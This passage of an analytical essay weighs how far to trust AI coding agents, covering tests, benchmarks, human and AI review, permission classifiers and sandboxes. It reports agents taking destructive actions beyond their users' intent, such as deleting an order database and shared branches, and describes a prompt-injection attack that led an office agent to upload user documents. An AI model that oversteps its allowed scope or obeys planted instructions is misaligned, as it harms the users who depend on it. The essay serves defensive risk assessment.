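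Willison worries about the normalization of deviance, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. It describes how people who deviate from a safe practice without harm come to see the deviation as normal. Willison sees a risk that each time an agent writes good code unsupervised, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment later.

He also gives the case for trusting it. When he managed engineers at larger organizations, his team used software from other teams without reading their code. If another team provided an image-resizing service, his engineers read the instructions, tried it on some images and investigated only if something went wrong. An agent that has done the same simple job correctly many times may deserve similar treatment.

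Willison's reservation is that the other team has a professional reputation to protect, whereas Claude Code has none and can't take accountability for its work. Accountability gives people a reason to be careful and determines who must put things right after a failure. A long record can partly make up for the missing incentive, because it shows how often the work is good whatever the worker's motives. But however long the record, the engineer or the company still has to answer for the code.

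Both sides of Willison's argument can be right about the same agent. Suppose an agent has written 200 simple database functions and careful reviewers have found no faults, which puts the upper bound on its fault rate at 1.5%. If an escaped fault would cost $3,000, the average loss without review is at most $45 per function, so a $50 review isn't worth buying. If a fault would cost $300,000, the average loss could be as high as $4,500, and the same review is well worth buying.

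The calculation works only if someone checked those 200 functions. When nobody reads the code, a "success" means only that nobody has noticed a fault yet. Willison has a similar difficulty judging other people's projects. Thorough tests and good documentation used to suggest that the author had taken care, but an agent can now produce both in half an hour. He would rather know that someone has used the software every day for two weeks. Two weeks of daily use without trouble is good evidence against constant failures, but it is still compatible with trouble on about one day in five.

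*Rachel's Ramblings*, another post on Fowler's website, points out that people built nearly all of today's production systems by hand, and that nobody yet has long-term experience with systems built the new way.

A team can check fewer changes and still estimate the fault rate by reading a random sample. If it merges 3,000 simple changes, reads 300 of them closely and finds no faults, the upper bound on the fault rate for all 3,000 is about 1%. The sample has to be random because engineers who choose what to read will tend to skip the changes they already trust. The bound applies only to that kind of change and to faults that a close reading would reveal.

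## What does passing the tests show?

A reviewer can read only a limited number of changes closely, but a computer can cheaply run thousands of tests on every change. The shop's tests still missed the discount error because nobody had written a test that used both SPRING and the staff code "Spring".

Passing the tests is evidence only about behaviour that someone thought to specify. The strength of that evidence depends on who chose the inputs and the expected results, and the coding agent often chooses both.

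### Slips and misreadings

An agent makes a slip when it understands the request but writes code that doesn't do what it intended, for example by typing "less than" where it needed "at most". It makes a misreading when it writes working code for the wrong request. Suppose an engineer asks for free shipping on orders over $50, meaning the amount the customer pays after discounts. The agent takes this to mean the price before discounts, so a $60 order with a $15 coupon ships free. If the agent also writes the tests, one of them may check that this order ships free, and that test will pass.

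Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, of which 15 contain slips and 5 come from misreading the request. Its own tests catch 90% of the slips and none of the misreadings, and all the sound changes pass.

| | Changes | Fail the tests | Pass the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Slip | 15 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Misreading | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 13.5 | 86.5 |

The tests have cut the number of faulty changes from 20 to 6.5. But about 7.5% of the changes that pass are still faulty, and over three quarters of those faults are misreadings.

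More tests from the same agent would help only a little. Even if they caught every slip, 5 of the 85 passing changes would be faulty (5.9%). Tests that still missed one slip in ten but caught two of the five misreadings would leave only 5.3% faulty. The engineer could get such tests by writing a few examples before the agent starts, such as "a $60 order with a $15 coupon pays for shipping". A second AI model could write them instead, but both models may misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

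The discount error cost the shop $12,000, and for a loss of that size the shop could accept an escape probability of up to 2.5%. The tests in this example leave an escape probability of 6.5% before anyone reviews the code, and even tests that caught every slip would leave 5%. A team with these figures would still need code review or a way to reduce the loss.

### Do maintainers agree with the tests?

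The percentages in that example are invented, but METR has measured how often a project's maintainers would reject changes that pass its tests. The changes came from attempts at SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark for coding agents. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 500 problems in the benchmark, drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a project's code and a description of a problem to fix, and tests then grade its change. The tests come from the project's own fix and the agent never sees them, so they are more independent than tests an agent writes itself.

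For the study, which METR published in March 2026, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They decided whether to accept each change or request more work, much as they normally would. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

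Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own past decisions. METR therefore also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. To adjust for this, METR divided the agents' merge rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. It also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. A small check supported this assumption, since the tests had wrongly rejected a good change for only one of 27 problems.

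After the adjustment, the agents' merge rate averaged about 24 percentage points below their test score. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half the changes that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

METR's margin of error doesn't account for uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 changes. The true figure could plausibly be from 54% to 80%. At 54%, the gap would shrink to about 15 points, which is still a large difference.

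The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some changes didn't solve the problem or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some were badly written, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, but more of its passing changes failed to do the basic job. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed and were rejected only for poor code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

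A badly written change may still work correctly, so the 24-point gap isn't an escape probability. Such a change can make later work slower and more error-prone without giving customers the wrong discount.

METR doesn't claim that agents are unable to satisfy maintainers. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally respond to comments and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' automatic checks, and they may have recognized some of the human changes. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the agents' changes easier to accept.

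The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so we can infer little from the size of the gap about the agents of late 2026. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing, but the trend was no longer significant when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

In the study, the estimated length of task an agent can do also depended heavily on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when the tests judged its work, but about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark contains few long tasks.

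### When the tests are wrong

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts check 1,699 problems and keeping the 500 that seemed fair. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

First, many of the tests reject correct work. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its older model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the code. One set of tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out.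 One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, though there may be more among the problems OpenAI didn't audit. If no model could solve those 82 fairly, the highest score a model could fairly get would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

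The second reason is that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain problems or their human-written fixes, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning drew on memorized information about roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting. A score that depends on such memorization won't carry over to a company's private code.

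OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. By then, the benchmark's best scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because their tests are so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers judged thin tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in OpenAI's AI-assisted review. The humans may have been too strict, but the difference is relevant to a team that asks an agent whether its tests are thorough enough.

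Companies' own tests can also be too strict or too thin. When a test is too strict, it blocks a good change and an engineer soon finds out why, but a bad change that passes a thin test goes unnoticed until it does harm. Teams are therefore likely to hear much more about the strict tests than about the thin ones.

### Grading the whole change

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the benchmark FrontierCode to measure what METR's maintainers were judging. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), open-source maintainers write the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, and a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed one. Others cover lesser matters such as readability. Tests check some of the criteria, and a language model judges others.

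Working code can fail a blocker. In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of that warning would go there.

Version 2.0 came out on October 27, 2026, with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) particularly emphasizes thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent could work out from the request and the code. For example, the request may describe a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another. If the shop's gift card codes also failed when typed in lower case, a thorough agent would fix that too, or at least mention it.

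The best score at launch was 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5. In Anthropic's comparison two weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The models didn't all run at the same effort setting. Paying for more effort doesn't always raise the score. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 a task and scored lower than it did one setting below.

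The 49.1% score is an average mark, not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. A change that fails any blocker gets zero, and one that clears them all gets partial or full marks depending on the other criteria, so at least 49.1% of the changes must clear the blockers. If those changes earned 80% of the marks on average, the share that cleared the blockers would be about 61%.

The rest is also not a failure rate that a company can apply to its own work. Maintainers designed these tasks to be hard, and Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on the previous version. In Kraishan's GitHub data, projects merged 71% of the agents' pull requests. Those agents were much older, but the data included plenty of easy work. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI, which tracks benchmarks, labels the previous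 version "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1*.

These benchmarks also don't record how much damage a failure would do. In *It's time to be right*, the written version of a 2026 talk, Amazon Web Services engineer Marc Brooker asks for benchmarks that measure severity. He points out that one success in ten attempts means little if the other nine were wrong in serious, hard-to-see ways. Two agents with the same score could cause very different average losses if one tends to leave untidy code and the other to corrupt data.

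### Recording what the software does now

A team can cover more behaviour without thinking of everything in advance by comparing what the software does before and after the agent changes it. A script runs the current version on many inputs and stores the results, then runs the new version on the same inputs and lists every difference. Programmers call these characterization tests. The team can delete them after the merge, so it hardly matters if they are untidy.

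Suppose the shop has 60 active codes and tries each one before and after the fix, both as written and in lower case. The lower-case versions should change from rejected to accepted, as the engineer asked, and the codes typed as written should give the same discount as before. But SPRING now takes half off, so it appears in the list of differences, and the shop learns about the fault before any customer does.

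This works even if the agent writes the script, because the old software supplies the expected results. The agent's misreading can't affect those results, though it can affect which inputs the agent tries.

The method can't show whether the old behaviour was right, and it can make an old bug look like something to preserve. It is also less useful for new features. In the free-shipping example, the list would include the $60 order that now ships free, but the engineer might think that difference was intended. Someone who knows what the request meant has to read the list, which takes longer as the list grows.

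### Testing rules, and testing the tests

An ordinary test specifies one input and its expected result. In property-based testing, an engineer states a rule that should always hold, and a program generates inputs to try to break it. For the shop, the rule might be that a public code never takes more off an order than advertised. Such a test can find the clash between SPRING and Spring even if the engineer never thought of it.

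The rule of three also applies to testing code on random inputs, where large samples are much easier to get. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, then 100 random inputs have only a 1% chance of revealing it, but 30,000 have a 95% chance. The shop would need six years to complete 30,000 tasks with an agent, whereas a computer can usually try 30,000 inputs on a small function within minutes. Testing the agent's code can therefore sometimes measure a risk that the agent's track record could not.

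The result applies only to the kind of input the program generates. If it made up random six-letter codes, mixing capitals and lower case, it would produce SPRING about once in 20 billion tries. It has to draw on the shop's real list of codes, and someone has to think to provide it. A property-based test also can't find a violation of a rule that nobody wrote down, and an agent that misread the request may write down the wrong rule.

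Mutation testing checks how well tests catch faults. A tool plants small faults in the code, such as a reversed comparison or a deleted line, and runs the tests after each one. If the tests still pass, they weren't checking the behaviour that fault changed. Teams often measure the share of lines their tests run instead, but a test can run a line without checking what it does.

FrontierCode includes a simpler version of this idea. Its graders run the agent's new tests on the original code, before the fix, where they should fail. If the tests pass, they don't distinguish the broken software from the repaired version. Any team can add this check with almost no effort.

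Planted faults resemble slips. If a tool plants 100 and the tests catch 90, the team has a rough estimate of the 90% in the worked example, though real slips may be harder to catch. The team learns nothing about the five misreadings. When an agent leaves out something the engineer wanted, there is no code for the tool to alter.

### Proof and the right specification

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the code must do, in a formal language such as Lean. A person or an agent then writes an argument that the code meets the specification, and a program checks each step. If every step holds, no input can make the code break the specification.

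For the discount fix, the specification might be that codes differing only in capitalization give the same discount. The agent's faulty change meets that specification, so the proof would be correct, but the shop would still lose $4,000 a day.

Now suppose the engineers also require every existing code to keep its present discount. No program can meet both requirements, because SPRING and Spring differ only in capitalization and have different discounts. Any attempt at a proof would fail, and the engineers would discover that they had to rename the staff code before changing anything else. In this case, the engineers benefit most from writing a fuller specification, and attempting the proof shows them that its requirements conflict.

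A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the code it covers. The shop's proof might assume that the database returns what the shop stored and that the payment company's system behaves as documented. If an assumption is false, the software can fail even though the proof is valid. The proof doesn't cover speed or running costs unless the specification includes them.

Writing proofs used to take experts so long that few companies could justify it for ordinary software, but AI is making it much cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. But nobody at the shop has written down everything its discounts are supposed to do, and the people who know parts of it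 may disagree.

AWS is trying to bring specifications and proof into agents' work. Brooker describes Strata, which uses Lean to let agents reason formally about code, and Cedar, a language for access rules meant to rule out whole classes of serious mistakes. Kiro, the agent in the dispute over the December outage, can work from a written specification to keep track of the larger aims as the software changes. Brooker treats property-based testing as a smaller example of the same approach.

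Brooker expects the number of defects to limit the use of agents more than the agents' abilities do, which is a good reason for AWS to invest in this work. But AWS is his employer and sells some of these projects, and he gives no figures for how many defects they prevent.

Some of AWS's tools also translate rules from ordinary language into formal ones, so engineers wouldn't have to learn a language like Lean. The translation can also introduce a misreading. If "orders over $50" refers to the price after discounts but a tool translates it as the price before discounts, the agent can prove that its code follows the wrong rule. An engineer who can't read the formal version can still check it by asking how it applies to a $60 order with a $15 coupon.

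## How much does review catch?

Tests and proofs can't show that a specification describes what the company wants, so most teams also have a person or another AI look at the agent's work. They use "review" for several jobs. In plan review, the agent describes what it intends to do, and an engineer accepts or corrects the plan before the work starts. During the task, a reviewer answers the agent's permission prompts. In code review, a reviewer reads the finished change.

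The three jobs can prevent different kinds of harm. Only a permission prompt shows the exact command before it runs. But when the shop's agent deleted the order history, a prompt would have shown the usual command for running the tests, without the forgotten setting that made it dangerous. Code review didn't prevent either loss, though plan review might have exposed the discount error if the agent had written that it would ignore capitalization in every discount code and the engineer had remembered the staff code.

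### Approving one command at a time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment on permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour.

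Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The AI classifier in auto mode, which decides whether each action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

This decline is usually called approval fatigue. People who have approved dozens of harmless requests pay less attention to the next one, so a company that adds prompts for safety may cause people to review all of them less carefully.

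Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. They could still be reviewing carefully, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans more critically than single commands. They may reject plans because they prefer a different design, though, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how much danger they catch. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

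Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, at the level of deleting rows from a production database or worse, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

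These percentages cover only the sessions that the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, there would be 63 flagged sessions with serious harm per million manual sessions and 72 per million auto-mode sessions. Auto mode would then look slightly worse. Anthropic's post doesn't give the flagging rates. Users also choose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for the jobs where serious harm is most likely.

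### How far can these figures be trusted?

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if the command ran, so an engineer whose own database was at risk might check more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated also tend to be more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what any particular engineer would catch. The decline over a session seems more likely to apply elsewhere, since engineers working on their own code also see long runs of harmless prompts.

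The classifier's 89% may be too high for real work, where dangerous commands are often less obvious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 real actions in which Claude went further than an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, asking an agent to clean up a pull request doesn't give it consent to overwrite the project's history. An outside test that used ambiguous requests found more misses. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier on high-stakes infrastructure.

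Even with an accurate catch rate, the shop couldn't calculate how much risk remains without knowing how often the agent tries to delete its order history. With no check, the average loss is $500 a task if the agent tries once in 10,000 tasks, and $5 if it tries once in a million. A person who catches 13.6% of such commands reduces those averages to $432 and $4.32, and a classifier that catches 89% reduces them to $55 and 55 cents. The classifier leaves about an eighth of the loss that the person does at either rate, but the shop doesn't know which rate applies.

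### How many faults do reviewers find in finished code?

Experience with permission prompts is weak evidence about code review, because reviewers have more time and more to read. There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that gave people agent-written changes and counted the defects they found.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 32 software practitioners reviewing four Python files with planted faults. People had written all the code, but some of it was labelled as AI-written. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but their eye movements were no more thorough. The researchers didn't measure how many faults participants found, so it's unknown whether the extra time helped.

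Formal inspections in the 1970s found up to 80% of errors before testing began, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). Those inspections used trained moderators, written checklists and face-to-face meetings. A colleague who reads a pull request between other tasks probably finds a smaller share.

The evidence on AI reviewers is better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 known bugs from 98 open-source repositories and traced each to the change that introduced it. AI agents then reviewed those changes without being told that a bug existed. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older, did so 47.7% of the time.

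These bugs came from the projects' history, so many of them were in code that people wrote. The score also doesn't count false alarms. When Yang and colleagues tested the agents on 800 changes from one large company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because finding more of the bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project. The agents also did worse on large, mixed changes.

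*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 agent-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but stricter tests and a further check of the labels classified 55 as wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at three effort settings. Depending on the model and setting, they accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones.

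Those miss rates are high partly because the tests had already removed the easier faults. Some of the "wrong" changes may also have been acceptable. An AI model rechecked all 55 cases and judged that the original request clearly required the behaviour in question in only 6. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort accepted one of those six, but six cases are too few for a reliable rate.

The reviewers sometimes noticed a defect and approved the change anyway. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the comments named the defect. A team that looks only at whether the AI approved a change would miss these warnings.

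Someone still has to read the comments and act on them. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The comments may also draw attention to minor problems over serious ones. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems but did not increase the number of serious ones they found or save them time.

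### Where should reviewers spend their time?

Agents can produce more changes each month, but reviewers can't read proportionally faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

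The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to about 84%. The company's revert rate didn't rise, which suggests that common faults didn't become more frequent, but a rare, serious fault would barely change the rate.

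Public projects also merge or reject a lot of agents' work without visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agents' pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review or were reviewed only by AI. Maintainers may have read some of them without leaving a comment.

*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) argues, as Osmani does, that teams should match the depth of review to the risk. Reading every line of every change would limit agents to the speed of their reviewers. A change to documentation may need very little checking, while a high-risk change may need separate tests, security checks and a review by the people responsible for that code.

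Suppose the shop has 100 changes a week and 20 hours to review them. Two percent of changes are faulty. A fault that review misses costs $300,000 in the 10 changes that affect payments and $3,000 in the other 90. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 35% of faults by spending just under 7 minutes on each change, 50% by spending 12 minutes and 80% by spending an hour.

| How the shop spends its 20 hours | Average weekly loss, payments | Average weekly loss, other changes | Total |
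|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes on every change | $30,000 | $2,700 | $32,700 |
| An hour on each payment change, just under 7 minutes on the rest | $12,000 | $3,510 | $15,510 |

The shop cuts its average loss by more than half without hiring anyone. It can't do this with a rule that treats all AI-assisted changes alike, such as the extra approval that Amazon denies having introduced.

The result depends on sorting the changes correctly. If the shop sorted them by length, the two-line discount fix would get the quick review even though it affected what customers paid. Sorting by what the code controls would give it a closer review. The shop could check its sorting by closely reading a random sample of the "low-risk" changes.

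Matching attention to risk means showing people fewer permission prompts. In auto mode, Anthropic lets Claude Code read files and edit the project's own code without a check by the classifier, since engineers can review and undo those edits. An agent in a sandbox needs even fewer prompts. When prompts are rarer, people may take them more seriously.

### When does a second reviewer help?

Adding a reviewer helps only if that person or model catches faults that the first one misses. Let m be the share of faults that the first reviewer misses, and c the share of those missed faults that the second reviewer also misses. Together they miss:

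m × c

If each reviewer misses 40% of faults and their mistakes are independent, the second also misses 40% of the faults the first missed (c = 40%), so together they miss 16%. If they miss the same faults, c is 100% and together they still miss 40%. The second review then takes time and makes the team more confident without catching any more faults.

At the shop, two engineers who had never heard of the staff code would both approve the discount fix, however carefully they read it. Someone who issues staff discounts might see the problem at once, even if they knew much less about programming.

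People judge the same code differently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 automatically generated fixes. Each fix received five judgments, and all five agreed for only 62.4% of the fixes. A second person's review can therefore add information, but the disagreement also means that some of these developers were wrong.

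### Can one model check another?

Asking the same model to review a change again may add very little. Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 repeat 20 of its reviews at high effort, and it gave the same verdict every time. With only 20 repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16%.

A model from another company may make different mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, but they would have found about 64% if their mistakes had been independent.

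Song's mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The records of Claude's reviews also lack the original output, which makes them hard to check.

Four of the studies contain enough detail to calculate how much two reviewers' mistakes overlapped. If the mistakes were independent, the last two columns of this table would match.

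| Study | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Share of all faults the second missed | Share the second missed among faults the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Auto-mode classifier | Paid tester | 86% | 95% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | Claude Haiku 5.5, high effort | 51% | 81% |
| Song | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | 57% | 69% |
| Yang and colleagues | The project's own review before merging | Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 36% |

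In every row, the second reviewer did worse on the faults the first had missed. Some faults are hard for everyone to see. The overlap in missed faults was largest between the two Claude 5.5 models, but the four studies differ too much to show that the models' shared origin was the reason. The last row is the most encouraging, because Claude Opus 5 found 64% of the bugs projects had discovered only after merging.

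Assuming that two reviewers miss faults independently can make a risky change look safe. In the earlier example, 6.5% of an agent's changes were faulty and still passed its tests. If the miss rates from Shen and colleagues' study applied to those faults, a review by Opus would reduce the escape probability to 3.1%. Adding Haiku would reduce it to 2.5%, the shop's limit for a $12,000 loss. An engineer who multiplied the two models' separate miss rates would get 1.6% and think the risk was well below the limit.

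A second model can also do harm if it can edit the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and then review the solutions. The reviewer could rewrite a solution but couldn't run it.

| Writer | Solved without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
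| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired 3 and broke 13. Claude's reviews greatly improved GPT-5.5's work, but Claude alone did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer, at about half the cost. On these tasks, a team with access to both models would have done better to have the stronger one write the code. A reviewer that can only comment on or block a change can't break working code, though it can still delay the change.

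The agent that wrote the code can also pass its mistakes on to reviewers. Yang and colleagues saw AI reviewers trust misleading descriptions of changes. Anthropic's classifier avoids this problem by design, because it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations. Code reviewers could read the original request and the code before the agent's summary.

Models from different companies may still lack the same information. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude always found the five textbook bugs planted in short functions. For bugs that required specialist knowledge of what the code was for, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate rates between known values, and all five of Claude's reviews criticised something else and declared the code correct. A panel of four models from three families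 showed the same dependence on specialist knowledge.

People seem better than AI reviewers at noticing what is missing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files teams write for their agents. In 78% of cases where a person and an AI both reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern the AI had missed. People commented much more often on missing content, while AI reviewers commented much more often on formatting. Reviewing instructions isn't the same as reviewing code, but the shop's reviewer missed the staff code for a similar reason. Giving an AI reviewer the full list of discount codes might help more than adding another model that hasn't seen the list.

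## How do limits on scope change the risk?

Tests and review make it less likely that a fault or a bad command gets through. A scope limit, which restricts what an agent or its change can reach, reduces the damage when one does. Scope limits are becoming more important, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, because the possible damage grows as people give agents more access, even as better models and safeguards steadily make failures less likely. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

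### Why a ceiling works without a probability

The online shop can't tell whether its agent will delete the order history once in 10,000 tasks or once in a million. Suppose the shop copies the database every four hours to a place the agent can't reach, and an engineer can restore a copy in an hour. If each hour of lost records or lost sales costs $2,000, a deletion now costs at most $10,000 instead of $5 million. The average loss is at most $1 a task at the higher rate and one cent at the lower rate, both small enough that the shop no longer needs to know which rate is right.

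The ceiling also makes the agent's record more useful. If delegating saves $300 a task after the cost of checking, the shop comes out ahead on average as long as fewer than 3% of tasks cause a deletion. By the rule of three, it needs about 100 tasks without a deletion to show that, which takes a week. With $5 million at stake, it would need 50,000, which would take ten years.

A ceiling makes the average size of a loss easier to estimate too. Under the Pareto distribution, with minimum loss m and tail exponent a, the mean loss is m × a/(a − 1). If no loss can exceed K, the mean becomes:

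m × [1 + (1 − (m/K)^(a − 1)) / (a − 1)]

The 1 is there because every incident costs at least m. The rest adds up the chances that the loss reaches each higher amount, stopping at K. With m at $1,000 and K at $10,000, the results are:

| Tail exponent a | Mean loss without a ceiling | Mean loss with a $10,000 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | $2,300 | $2,100 |
| 1.5 | $3,000 | $2,400 |
| 1.1 | $11,000 | $3,100 |
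| 0.8 | infinite | $3,900 |

Even with records of 30 destructive incidents, the shop could say only that a was probably between 0.8 and 1.8. Without a ceiling, the mean could be anywhere from $2,300 to infinity. With the ceiling, the highest plausible mean is less than twice the lowest. Even a looser ceiling of $100,000 would keep the mean between $2,200 and $8,600. This is why Taleb's advice to change one's exposure works even when one can't estimate the tail well.

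### Limits on the agent while it works

An engineer can start by giving the agent a small task, which takes fewer steps and leaves less to check. But the wording of a request doesn't restrict what the agent can reach, and PocketOS lost its database during a routine task. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a codebase). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

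OWASP, a software security nonprofit, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that agents routinely edit files unrelated to the request. Reviewers who focus on the requested change then miss those edits. A team can automatically flag every edit outside the folders named in the task. This limits the code an agent can change unnoticed, but not the commands it can run.

A sandbox restricts an agent's commands because the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. The agent needs less supervision in the sandbox, and Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%.

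A sandbox can fail through connections it is meant to allow. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, could connect only to approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. Outsiders showed that instructions in a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to that service using an attacker's account key. The sandbox allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry any key except the one issued for that session.

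Links can also lead out of a sandbox, as the 614 junctions led out of the old mirror in the September deletion. A sandbox has to resolve a link's destination before allowing or blocking access. Anthropic found that well-established isolation tools held up and that the failures were in parts it had built itself, so a small company should probably not write its own sandbox.

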